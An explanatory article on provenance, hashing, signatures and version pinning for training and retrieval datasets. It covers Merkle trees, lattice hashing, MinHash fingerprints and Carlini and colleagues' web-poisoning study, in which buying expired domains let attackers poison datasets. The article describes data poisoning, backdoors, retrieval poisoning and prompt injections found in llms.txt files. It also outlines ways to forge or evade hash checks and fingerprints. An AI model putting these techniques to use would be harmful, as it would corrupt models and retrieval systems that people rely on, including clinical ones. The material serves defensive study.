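# Provenance, signing and version pinning for training and retrieval datasets

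## What a dataset is made of and what can be checked about it

A dataset is a collection of records that a program learns from or searches. A record can be the text of a web page, a photograph with its caption or a chapter of a medical guideline, and it usually carries metadata such as an address, a date or a language. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from trillions of words. Many systems also search a separate set of documents while they answer. The people who build these systems usually rely on data that others wrote, host and can often still edit.

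Provenance records, signatures and version pins help manage that dependence. Engineers adopted them from software distribution, where people who download a program want to know that it is the one its maker released. This is harder to check for a dataset, which can have millions of contributors and changes form several times before training starts.

### From a web page to a training run

Take a page about wound care on the website of a small clinic. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the public web, fetches it with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically and saves what it finds. The organisation's October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) puts the sources of that month's archive at 40.2 million hosts under 33.1 million registered domain names, which gives a rough idea of how many outsiders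 control what goes in. (Only rough, because one company may own hundreds of domains, while thousands of strangers may write on a single forum.)

Until the crawler arrives, the clinic's web editor and anyone who steals the editor's password can change the page. Any visitor can change a wiki page. If the clinic lets its domain name lapse, whoever buys the name decides what the address shows. Once Common Crawl has stored a copy, these people can no longer change that copy, but Common Crawl's staff and the companies that store its files can.

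Developers seldom publish the remaining steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception and gives counts for most stages. The model's developers started from 104 Common Crawl archives containing 252.6 billion documents. They stripped out the web formatting, but for some archives they reused text that another project, DCLM, had already extracted, so the dataset also depends on DCLM's work. They then applied a blocklist of addresses, limits on length and symbols, a search for spam phrases, and a program that keeps only English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Whoever maintains the blocklist or the language program can control whether the clinic's page stays in, without changing its text.

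Next the developers removed exact duplicates, which left 12.8 billion documents, and then near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion. From each cluster of near-duplicates they kept the document with the latest crawl date, so if someone changed a single dosage on the clinic's page in 2024, the altered page can replace the correct copy from 2019. Other pipelines may keep both. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that captures of the same page from different dates can differ just enough to get through the usual near-duplicate filter, and added a further step to catch them. The Olmo developers also cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from the remaining documents, so the training text may not match any page that was ever on the web.

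They sampled the final training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from this pool. About three quarters of the tokens came from 3.15 billion web documents. Although the project is unusually open, the mix that the public can download is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled.

By this stage the clinic and Common Crawl are no longer involved, and only the developer's own staff or someone who breaks into its storage could alter the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, tells organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment they receive it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, matches each unsigned stage of the training pipeline with the attack it permits.

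Training then turns the text into weights, the numbers that determine a model's output. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and each training step adjusts them in response to about 8 million tokens at once. At two bytes each, the weights take up some 64 gigabytes. The training text, at roughly four and a half bytes per token, takes up about 25 terabytes, nearly 400 times as much. No document is stored in its own place in the weights, and nobody can extract a list of sources from them. Models do recite some passages, and statistical tests can look for single documents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines membership inference as an attack to determine whether a given sample was in the training set. But such a test needs a candidate document to start from. Tracing a model's behaviour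 back to the records responsible is harder still when the records repeat each other, and *Under the Influence* (2026) removed duplicates from its own corpus before trying it. A developer who wants to show what went into a model has to keep the evidence before and during training.

### From a guideline to an answer

A hospital might keep 1,000 guideline documents, most from medical societies and government agencies and some from its own departments, and want a chatbot to answer staff questions from them. It would probably use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question.

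In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) built a small version at the university hospital in Düsseldorf. They downloaded two German guidelines, one on narrowed carotid arteries (version 2.1) and one on stroke (version 5.1), and split them into 770 chunks of at most 1,024 characters. A second model converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. The system embedded each question too, found the five nearest chunks and passed them to the language model. With these chunks, GPT-4o-mini answered 57.6% of 85 test questions correctly, up from 20.0% without them. At the same number of chunks per document, the imaginary hospital's 1,000 documents would yield about 385,000 chunks.

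Fewer people handle a guideline on this route than handle the clinic's web page, but each has more influence on the result. The publisher can revise the guideline, as can anyone who controls the publisher's website. The employee who downloads it can pick the wrong file. Colleagues with write access to the shared folder can edit it, as can the administrator of the database that holds the chunks. Software can also damage it accidentally. In Düsseldorf, some tables became unreadable when the program processed the PDFs. Such a database typically stores each passage both as an embedding for searching and as text for the model to read, so someone could rewrite the text without changing the embedding, and the search would still find the passage as before.

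### Poisoning, and what it takes to undo it

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of data at any of these points so that a model trained on the data, or a system that retrieves it, misbehaves as the attacker wishes. The result might be a wrong answer to one particular question, or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase. Poisoning a tiny share of the records can be enough. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for the training stage and "resource control" when an attacker modifies documents that a model reads at run time, but *PoisonedRAG*, a paper in their bibliography, is about the second kind of attack.

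The distinction matters in practice because the remedies take such different amounts of work. Suppose the hospital discovers a doctored dosage table. If the document is only in the retrieval collection, staff can delete it and rebuild the search index, and the next answer will draw on the remaining documents. But they have to find every copy of its text. The system in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, for instance, stores guideline text in overlapping segments of three different lengths, so a single sentence can appear in several entries.

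Deleting the document does not affect a model already trained on it, because the model's weights still reflect it. The reliable way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which can mean repeating most of the computation. Developing the base model accounted for more than 90% of the computing effort behind *Olmo 3*. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training data, and approximate forms of it may avoid full retraining. If a hospital has put its guidelines in a retrieval collection and also fine-tuned a model on them (trained it further on them), it needs both deletion and retraining.

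### A list of addresses or a stored copy

The datasets discussed so far include the content itself, but many do not. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, distinguish two forms of distribution. In a distributed dataset, the maintainer publishes N pairs (*url*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ), where *url*ᵢ is a web address and *c*ᵢ is a label or caption. The maintainer saw the content at time *t*ᵢ, but each user fetches it at some later time *t*ᵢ′ and receives whatever the address serves by then. In a centralised dataset, the curator publishes the content *x*ᵢ itself, as it stood at *t*ᵢ. A distributed dataset is more plainly called a dataset index, and a centralised one a snapshot.

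For the hospital, an index would be a spreadsheet with 1,000 links and a snapshot would be a folder with 1,000 PDFs. Two departments that use the same spreadsheet in different months can end up with different guidelines, and neither will notice. The folder avoids this, but it also preserves any error or vandalism on the page on the day of the download. Maintainers still choose indexes because storing or republishing large amounts of other people's material costs money, creates privacy problems and can lead to copyright claims. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the images themselves take up several hundred terabytes. Some attacks on web datasets exploit the gap between *t*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ′.

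A dataset called an "index" may point to live pages, which is riskier, or to stored copies, depending on where the bytes come from when a user requests them. Common Crawl's "URL index" has one row for every page it has crawled. As *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains, each row points to the page's stored bytes, so a user who follows the pointer gets the archived copy without contacting the live site. The search index over the hospital's chunks is a different kind of index.

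### Four questions about the data

A hash, or digest, can show whether two files contain the same bytes. It is a short value of fixed length computed from data, such that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. If the hospital recomputes a guideline's hash and gets the expected value, the file is unchanged. Altering even one comma gives a different value. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for running language models on local machines, notes that the comparison is only as secure as the way the user obtained the expected value. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it.

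A signature is a value made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to check that the keyholder approved the dataset's exact bytes. In the format that *Sentry* (2025) adopts for machine-learning files, the signature covers a statement containing the files' hashes. A signature doesn't show that the keyholder read the files, since a clerk can sign all 1,000 guidelines without reading any of them.

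A provenance record is an account of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. For a guideline, it might include the publisher, the download address and date, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF. Anyone can write such a record, so *Caleta* distinguishes declared provenance from authenticated provenance, where a trusted channel establishes who supplied the data.

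A version pin is a reference that fixes one exact version of a dataset, ideally by its hash. A hash is more reliable than a label such as "Version 5.1" because a publisher could reissue a corrected file under the same number, but the corrected file would have a different hash.

People often treat these questions as one, and official vocabulary encourages it. The definition of "data integrity" that NSA quotes from the US intelligence agencies starts with the degree to which data can be trusted because of their provenance and lineage, and then, for data in transit, covers whether anyone has changed them unexpectedly. But the questions can easily have different answers. If a colleague emails a guideline whose hash matches the publisher's, the bytes are right but the route they took is unknown. A society's signed edition from 2012 is genuine but out of date, and such editions could be included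 in collections like the one in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, whose 109 guidelines and consensus papers span 2012 to 2024. When the hospital's software turns a PDF into chunks, the origin stays the same but the bytes change completely, so checking the PDF's hash won't show that a table is missing from the chunks.

### Is the content true and harmless?

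Users mostly care about this fifth question, and the answer can be no even when all four checks succeed. Suppose the hospital's collection includes a 2001 evidence report from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body. *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival* says that the report ranked giving beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) around the time of surgery second among practices for preventing surgical deaths. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, official bodies turned the advice into measures of good care after DECREASE, a Dutch trial published in 1999, reported a large survival benefit. *Effect of Perioperative β-Blockers on Pulmonary Complications* says that DECREASE included fabricated data. A much larger trial later found more deaths and strokes among treated patients, and *Beta-blocker efficacy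 across different cardiovascular indications* reports one extra death for every 214 patients treated in non-cardiac surgery and one heart attack avoided for every 72. In 2013 the agency withdrew its endorsement for surgical patients in general. Doctors still disagree about particular groups; the cohort study found lower mortality among beta-blocker users after hip fracture surgery, though it was retrospective.

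The 2001 report would pass these checks even though the trial data behind it were fabricated. Its hash matches, the agency could honestly sign it as its own work, and its provenance record would show no faults. The checks would not detect the fabrication because it happened before there was a report to hash. A version pin would make matters worse by keeping the 2001 text in place after the agency had changed its advice.

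Hostile text can pass in the same way. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files from its July 2026 crawl. Websites publish these files for language models to read, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack a model that reads them. The archive rightly preserves those files unchanged. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed provenance or an inventory of components as proof that a system is safe, and the warning also applies to datasets.

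The four checks still help once somebody has found the bad content by other means. A hospital that knows exactly which documents it holds, and in which versions, can locate the 2001 report in minutes. Finding out that the report is bad requires judging its content, which is much harder to do for every document in a large dataset. Clinicians can read 1,000 guidelines, but one person reading a document per second, nonstop, would need about a century to get through the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's training mix.

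## Hashes: checking that the data are unchanged

Olmo 3's training text is too long for anyone to read in full, but one computer can check in about a day whether it still matches the hashes recorded earlier.

### What a hash function guarantees

SHA-256, a US federal standard hash function, turns data of any length into a 256-bit (32-byte) hash, which programs usually display as 64 hexadecimal digits. There are far more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. The function is still useful because nobody knows a practical way to find two such files.

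Cryptographers distinguish three security properties of hash functions. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different one with the same hash. Preimage resistance means that, given a hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.

Which of these properties a dataset needs depends on who wrote its records. Someone who wants to replace a medical society's published guideline has to match a hash they did not choose, so they need a second preimage. With SHA-256, finding one by guessing would take about 2^256 attempts. But a contributor can prepare a harmless document and a harmful one together, varying both until their hashes match. They submit the harmless one, wait for the curator to record its hash, and then swap the files. For this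 they need only a collision, which takes about 2^128 attempts to find by guessing. Datasets that accept documents from strangers therefore depend on collision resistance, the easiest of the three properties to break.

Attackers have exploited a weak hash function before. Around 2010, the Flame malware spread through an Iranian government network disguised as a Windows update. Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026) recounts how the attackers used a collision in MD5, an older hash function, to forge a certificate that authenticated their update server.

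SHA-256 is much harder to attack. It mixes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers measure their progress by how many of those steps they can attack. In *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 38 steps, but that attack needs 2^104.3 operations, which no computer could perform. Their 36-step attack needs 2^58.1 and is practical. Some users want a wider safety margin. According to Head Topics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security*, the Ethereum Foundation preferred Keccak-256 partly because collision attacks on it have reached only 5 of its 24 rounds.

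AI systems now find cryptographic weaknesses too, though hash functions have held up so far. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, a reply to Anthropic's July results, Aumasson (2026) notes that the company's model improved an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES, a standard cipher, but found no attack on the full version. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but they urged a faster move to post-quantum standards. These standards replace signature and key-exchange schemes, which are probably where the weaknesses are.

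### Manifests

The simplest way to hash a dataset is to make a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. For the hospital's 1,000 guidelines, the hashes take up 32 kilobytes. A program checks each file in a copy of the folder against the manifest, so staff can see which files don't match.

The manifest has to tie each hash to a file name. If it held only hashes, someone could swap the names of the adult and child dosage tables and every hash would still be on the list. The program also has to reject files that aren't in the manifest. If it checks only the listed files, it will miss any document that someone has added to the folder, and one may be enough to attack a retrieval collection.

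Staff can then hash the manifest itself. Any change to a file changes its line in the manifest and therefore this final hash, so 32 bytes are enough to check the whole folder. However, someone who wants to check a single guideline against those 32 bytes needs the entire manifest.

### A Merkle tree over eight documents

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle described in 1979, removes that drawback. Take eight guidelines, d1 to d8. Write H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two values end to end. First hash each document, so that h1 = H(d1) and so on up to h8. Then hash the results in pairs:

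- A = H(h1 ‖ h2), B = H(h3 ‖ h4), C = H(h5 ‖ h6), D = H(h7 ‖ h8)
- E = H(A ‖ B), F = H(C ‖ D)
- R = H(E ‖ F)

```
                     R
            E                 F
        A       B         C       D
      h1 h2   h3 h4     h5 h6   h7 h8
```

R is the root. If someone changes a dosage in d6, then h6, C, F and R change. The other eleven of the fifteen values stay the same.

A pharmacist who has d6 and a trustworthy copy of R can check the document without seeing the other seven. Whoever holds the collection sends an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h5, D and E. The pharmacist computes h6 from the document, C from h5 and h6, F from C and D, and finally H(E ‖ F), which should equal R.

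A forger who sends a false d6 with made-up hashes that also lead to R must have found a collision in SHA-256. The forged calculation and the true one both end in R. If their inputs to the last step differ, those inputs are a collision. If they are the same, the forged F equals the true F, and the same reasoning applies to the step that produced F, then to C, and then to h6. The inputs at h6 are the false document and the true one, which differ, so if there is no collision in the steps above h6, there is one at h6.

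The argument assumes that everyone agrees on what goes into each hash, which designers can get wrong. The 64 bytes h5 ‖ h6 hash to C, so a forger could present those bytes as a "document" in a shorter tree. Designers prevent this by adding one prefix to documents and a different one to pairs before hashing. Joining the fields inside a record can cause a similar problem. *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes hashing each record's identifier, its label and the hashes of its two files, joined end to end. If a programmer joined them as plain text without separators, identifier 12 with label 3 would give the same bytes as identifier 1 with label 23. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic schemes and lists variable-length encodings without boundaries among the recurring faults. Putting each field's length before its content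 fixes the problem.

### Five billion records

A flat list of hashes for the five billion images in LAION-5B would take up 160 gigabytes. A Merkle tree over the same records has 33 levels above the record hashes, so an inclusion proof is 33 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte, and the root is still 32 bytes. The publisher must either store the full tree, which is about twice the size of the flat list, or recompute parts of it on demand.

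Even with proofs this small, checking only a random sample of records works poorly against poisoning. If an attacker has altered one record in every 10,000, a user who checks 1,000 random records has about a 10% chance of hitting an altered one. Raising that to 95% takes about 30,000 records and 32 megabytes of proofs, which is still far less data than several hundred terabytes of images. But if the attacker has altered only 50 records out of five billion, sampling is practically hopeless, and the user has to hash everything.

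Hashing a large dataset can take hours. In tests reported in *Sentry*, by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, a conventional processor took up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte language model. At that speed, hashing Olmo 3's 25 terabytes of training text would take about 21 hours. SHA-256 must process a single file in order, because each block's calculation needs the previous block's result. A Merkle tree lets many processors hash different records at once.

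### Lattice hashing for shuffled data

Training programs usually shuffle records and may mix several publishers' datasets in one batch. A Merkle tree fixes the order of the records, so a program that receives them shuffled must either hold the tree in memory or fetch a separate proof for each record.

Lattice hashing replaces the tree with addition. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes the version called LtHash. A function h turns each record into 2 kilobytes, which the program treats as a row of 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each. It then adds the rows position by position and discards anything that overflows:

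LtHash({M1, …, Mk}) = h(M1) + h(M2) + … + h(Mk), with each position taken modulo 2^16

In a toy version of LtHash, each record hashes to three digits, and each digit is added separately, modulo 10. Three records with the values (3, 9, 4), (8, 2, 7) and (5, 5, 1) total (6, 6, 2), in whatever order a program adds them. Subtracting the second record gives (8, 4, 5), which is also the total of the first and third. If two sets S and T have no records in common, LtHash(S) + LtHash(T) = LtHash(S ∪ T). Several machines can therefore each hash a different part of a dataset and add their totals at the end. A curator who corrects one record subtracts its old value and adds the new one, without rehashing the other records. Facebook uses this to check configuration updates that its machines pass to one another.

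The documentation for the software library *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, on docs.rs, notes that adding the same record 2^16 (65,536) times produces a collision. This happens because 65,536 copies of any number add up to zero modulo 65,536. An attacker could therefore insert 65,536 copies of a poisoned record without changing the total. Attaching a unique number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

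Numbering the records also makes changes to their order detectable. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) explains that a list b1, …, bn can be hashed as the set of pairs (1, b1), …, (n, bn). The hash then depends on each record's position in the original list, but a program can read the pairs in any order. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for proving properties of generative models, uses this method for datasets too large for the protected memory of the processor that checks them. An untrusted computer supplies the records out of order, each with its position. The paper proves that an attacker's chance of passing off a wrong record is no greater than the chance of finding a collision in the underlying hash.

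### Sentry: hashing while the data load

*Sentry* applies lattice hashing to training data on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that performs most of the training computation. As each batch arrives, the program hashes its records, sorts the hashes by publisher and adds each one to that publisher's running total. The batch then goes on to training. After the last batch, the program checks each total against the one the publisher signed. A developer can therefore shuffle the records of 16 publishers together and still check each publisher's contribution separately.

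Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory and compared it with a conventional "naive" method on a 64-core AMD processor. They used 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and about 40,000 text items from HellaSwag. The time-critical part of the check ran up to 180 times faster on the GPU. The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text, partly because data loading and decoding also moved to the GPU. With batches of 32, checking took 41% of the pipeline's time for images and 76% for text with the naive method, compared with 13% and 5% with Sentry. Increasing the number of publishers from one to 128 added about 15% to the checking time.

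These datasets are small. The CIFAR-10 images total about 154 megabytes, and Olmo 3's training text is about 160,000 times as large. Hashing should scale well, because the work per record stays the same as the dataset grows. Storage may be the limit instead, since loading already took up to 84% of the pipeline's time in these tests.

The timing of the design's check matters more than its speed. It compares the totals only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on all of the data. The developer has to either check the data in a separate pass before training or risk discarding the training if the totals don't match. A Merkle proof would let the developer reject a bad record on arrival.

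The other is that Sentry shortens the total from LtHash's 2 kilobytes to 64 bytes, or 512 bits, which makes forgery far easier. An attacker who can rewrite k records can prepare many variants of each, with tiny differences in the pixels, and then look for a combination that adds up to the signed total. The standard technique, the generalised birthday attack, takes roughly k × 2^(512 / (1 + log₂ k)) steps. For 32,768 records, fewer than CIFAR-10 contains, that is about 2^47 steps, well below the 2^58.1 of the practical attack on shortened SHA-256. The same attack would be infeasible at LtHash's full length. Gan and Ghodsi want their system to withstand someone who has taken over the site that hosts the dataset, and who could therefore rewrite every record.

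### What counts as the same dataset

People who ask whether two datasets are "the same" often mean something looser or stricter than identical bytes.

Reordering the records changes the Merkle root. A lattice hash changes if the program renumbers the records, but stays the same if each record keeps its original number or has none. Someone who only wants to know which documents a model learned from can ignore the order. But order affects the trained weights, so anyone who hopes to repeat a training run exactly needs to pin the order too, perhaps by hashing a separate list of record numbers in the sequence used.

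Hash checks on web images often fail for innocent reasons. If a website saves its photographs again at a lower quality, each picture looks the same to a visitor, but its file hash is completely different. *Sentry* hashes the decoded pixels instead of the file, so its check still passes after a change of file format that preserves every pixel. The check would fail after ordinary JPEG compression, which alters pixels slightly. This is arguably the right result, because an attacker can also hide a poisoned pattern in slight alterations to pixels.

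Text has the opposite problem, because the file can stay identical while the model's input changes. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might cut "beta-blocker" into two pieces in one version and four in the next. Two developers whose text files have the same hash can therefore train on different sequences of tokens. A hash of the tokenised files would reveal the difference, but it would also change whenever someone updated the tokeniser, even if the text stayed the same. A careful developer records both hashes and the tokeniser's version.

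Labels are the most dangerous case, because a checker can leave them out. *Poisoned Acoustics* tested a program that identifies vehicles by their sound, trained on a dataset of about 9,600 recordings. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, about a quarter of the trucks used for training, made the program mistake 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The audio files were unchanged, so a manifest of them would still have matched. The proposed remedy is to include the label in each record's hash, so that a single flipped label changes the Merkle root. Sentry appears to have this gap, since it stores each record's label beside the hash but computes the hash from the raw image alone.

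To interpret a published hash, users need a description of which fields it covers and whether the publisher computed it before or after decoding, cleaning and tokenising.

### Approximate matching and who can fool it

Exact hashes often fail on harmless changes. Methods that tolerate such changes are useful for finding related data, but an adversary can fool them.

A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image's general appearance, so that a resized or recompressed copy gets the same code or a similar one. This would solve the problem of the re-saved photographs. But the hash ignores small changes by design, and an attacker can poison an image with such changes. Unrelated images can also share a code. In August 2021 programmers extracted NeuralHash, a perceptual hash, from Apple's software and soon produced unrelated pictures with identical codes. Cryptographers have looked for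 designs that better resist attack. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (2019) studies how to compress data so that a chosen property, such as how close two inputs are, is preserved even when an attacker knows the function. Even a perfect design of this kind would accept a poisoned image that was close enough to the original.

Similarity fingerprints compare whole datasets. *Datasig*, a prototype from the security company Trail of Bits, uses a technique called MinHash. It hashes every record, runs the results through 400 different functions and keeps the smallest output of each. Those 400 minima are the fingerprint. For any one function, the chance that two datasets have the same minimum equals their Jaccard index, which is the number of records they share divided by the number of distinct records across both. The proportion of matching minima therefore estimates the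 overlap without anyone having to share the data.

Trail of Bits tested fingerprints for estimating dataset overlap on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. The estimated overlap between the training set and half of itself was 52.5%, compared with a true value of 50%. For the test images and the full collection, the estimate was 13% and the true value was 14.28%. The expected error is about 5%, and longer fingerprints reduce it. This is accurate enough to show that two models probably learned from much the same data, or that a dataset has changed a lot between versions.

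MinHash is far too coarse to detect tampering. If someone replaces one of the 60,000 training images, there is about a 99% chance that all 400 minima stay the same. It also wouldn't reliably reveal a few known bad records in a large dataset. If 48 of the 60,000 images were poisoned, the overlap between the bad set and the full set would be 0.08%, and most comparisons would show no match.

A deliberate attacker can replace more than 99% of the images without changing the dataset's fingerprint. At most 400 of the 60,000 images supply a minimum, and anyone who can compute fingerprints can work out which ones. The attacker keeps those images and replaces the rest, discarding any candidate replacement that would produce a new minimum. Fewer than one in a hundred candidates would do so.

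## Datasets gathered from a changing web

A hash check works only if someone recorded the hash while the data were still good, and in 2022 the maintainers of large web datasets almost never published hashes. Hundreds of papers had already studied how poisoned data affect a model, but most assumed that an attacker could get the data into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues examined whether an attacker could, and described two ways to do it that need little money and no inside help.

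In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a web address serves after the maintainer has listed it in a dataset index, so people who later download from the index get different content from what the maintainer saw. Frontrunning poisoning affects people who use snapshots. The attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if a moderator removes it from the live page minutes later.

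### Buying part of someone else's dataset

LAION-400M is a list of 408 million image addresses with captions. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain name on the list can serve any picture at its old addresses. Every later download of the dataset fetches the new picture, so the buyer doesn't need to know when someone will download it. The buyer can't change the captions, because they are stored in the list itself.

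To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by resellers, which are expensive and slow to buy. Later they added three datasets from 2023. These are some of their results:

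| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
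| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | not measured |

Older datasets have generally lost a larger share of their domains, but newer ones are so much bigger that the same money buys far more images. $1,000 would buy domains hosting about 750,000 images in COYO-700M, compared with about 190 in the older PubFig. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of it was for sale for less than $1,000, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime. At July 2023 prices, 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year.

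The attack affects only people who download the images after the purchase, so the researchers checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets and logged requests for a year, returning an error instead of a picture. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from crawlers unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted a machine as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed addresses on those six domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed addresses. By this measure, they found more than 800 downloads in six months. The real exposure was probably larger, since many people download only a subset of the biggest datasets and some spread a download over several machines.

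### A thousand pictures in 400 million

Owning some of the images helps an attacker only if the model learns the wrong thing from them. Earlier experiments used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker write the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested the harder case, using LAION-400M with its original captions. They altered only their own copy of the dataset, then used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text.

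For example, to make the model mistake an unrelated picture for an apple, they replaced 1,000 images with that picture, choosing images whose captions mentioned apples and whose domains were for sale. A thousand images are 0.00025% of the dataset, so random spot checks would probably miss them. The researchers did this for ten kinds of object in the same training run, and the attack worked on 60% of the targets. They also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mark ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The paper gives the success rate for this second attack as above 90% in the main text and 90% in an appendix.

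These rates come from one model and ten targets of each kind. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Still, the experiment shows that the attack can work at this scale with captions the attacker didn't choose. An attack may cost more than $60, because the cheapest 40,000 images may not include 1,000 with the right words in their captions. The researchers allowed themselves to spend up to $1,000 on domains for each set of ten targets.

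The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack in the wild. They looked for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. For CC3M, they had the original images, and among domains hosting more than ten of them they found one match, which belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more candidates, but the owners had only let their registrations lapse, and the images had been converted to another format.

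The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. Nobody had saved the original images, only numerical summaries of them. Judging by those summaries, 175 million images had changed within five months of release. The researchers examined a few thousand of the 4.1 million domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Their search pattern would have missed any hijacked site whose registration had stayed with the same owner.

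### What a strict hash check discards

In the proposed defence, the maintainer publishes a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address, and the download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match.

A strict hash check also rejects the many images that have changed for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC3M images they had downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, and leave the user with a third of the original dataset. The loss is probably uneven, because a large hosting company can alter every image it serves by changing its image software.

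Hardly any of those 1.8 million discarded images would be malicious. About 34,000 images, or 1.04% of CC3M, were on expired domains. Even if attackers had bought all of those domains, the images on them would make up fewer than one in fifty of the discarded images. The researchers counted the lost images but didn't measure the loss in a trained model's accuracy, which may be proportionally much smaller.

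NSA and its partner agencies recommend the same check and add that curators should periodically download the data again and remove or review anything that has changed. Review could keep many harmless images in the dataset, since the curator can approve the new version and issue a new hash. Working nonstop at one image per second, a person would need three weeks to review CC3M's 1.8 million changed images and five and a half years to review the 175 million in LAION-400M.

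The paper's reviewers complained in their meta-review for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no flaw in established security methods. The researchers answered that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked this protection. They compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that still succeeds because programmers don't always use the known remedy. The reviewers are right that the attack involves no new cryptography. But the CC3M figures show why a maintainer who knows about the safeguard might still leave it out, which is harder to fix than a lack of awareness.

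### Who checks hashes now

By the 2024 revision of Carlini and colleagues' paper, maintainers had added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six datasets: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an opt-in hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional too because, the researchers write, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

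Nobody kept LAION-400M's original images, so the hashes added years later were presumably computed from a later download. Two users can compare these hashes to confirm that they have the same picture, but not that it is the picture the maintainers first matched with the caption.

Other datasets were poorly protected. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC all came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, and none included hashes of the images. COYO-700M had perceptual hashes, which an attacker can fool. An earlier LAION-5B release included hashes, but only of each address and caption, so a new owner of the address could replace the image without changing the hash.

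Publishing hashes also achieves little if the download program doesn't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two small collections of celebrity photographs, have image hashes but no official downloader. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the images. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

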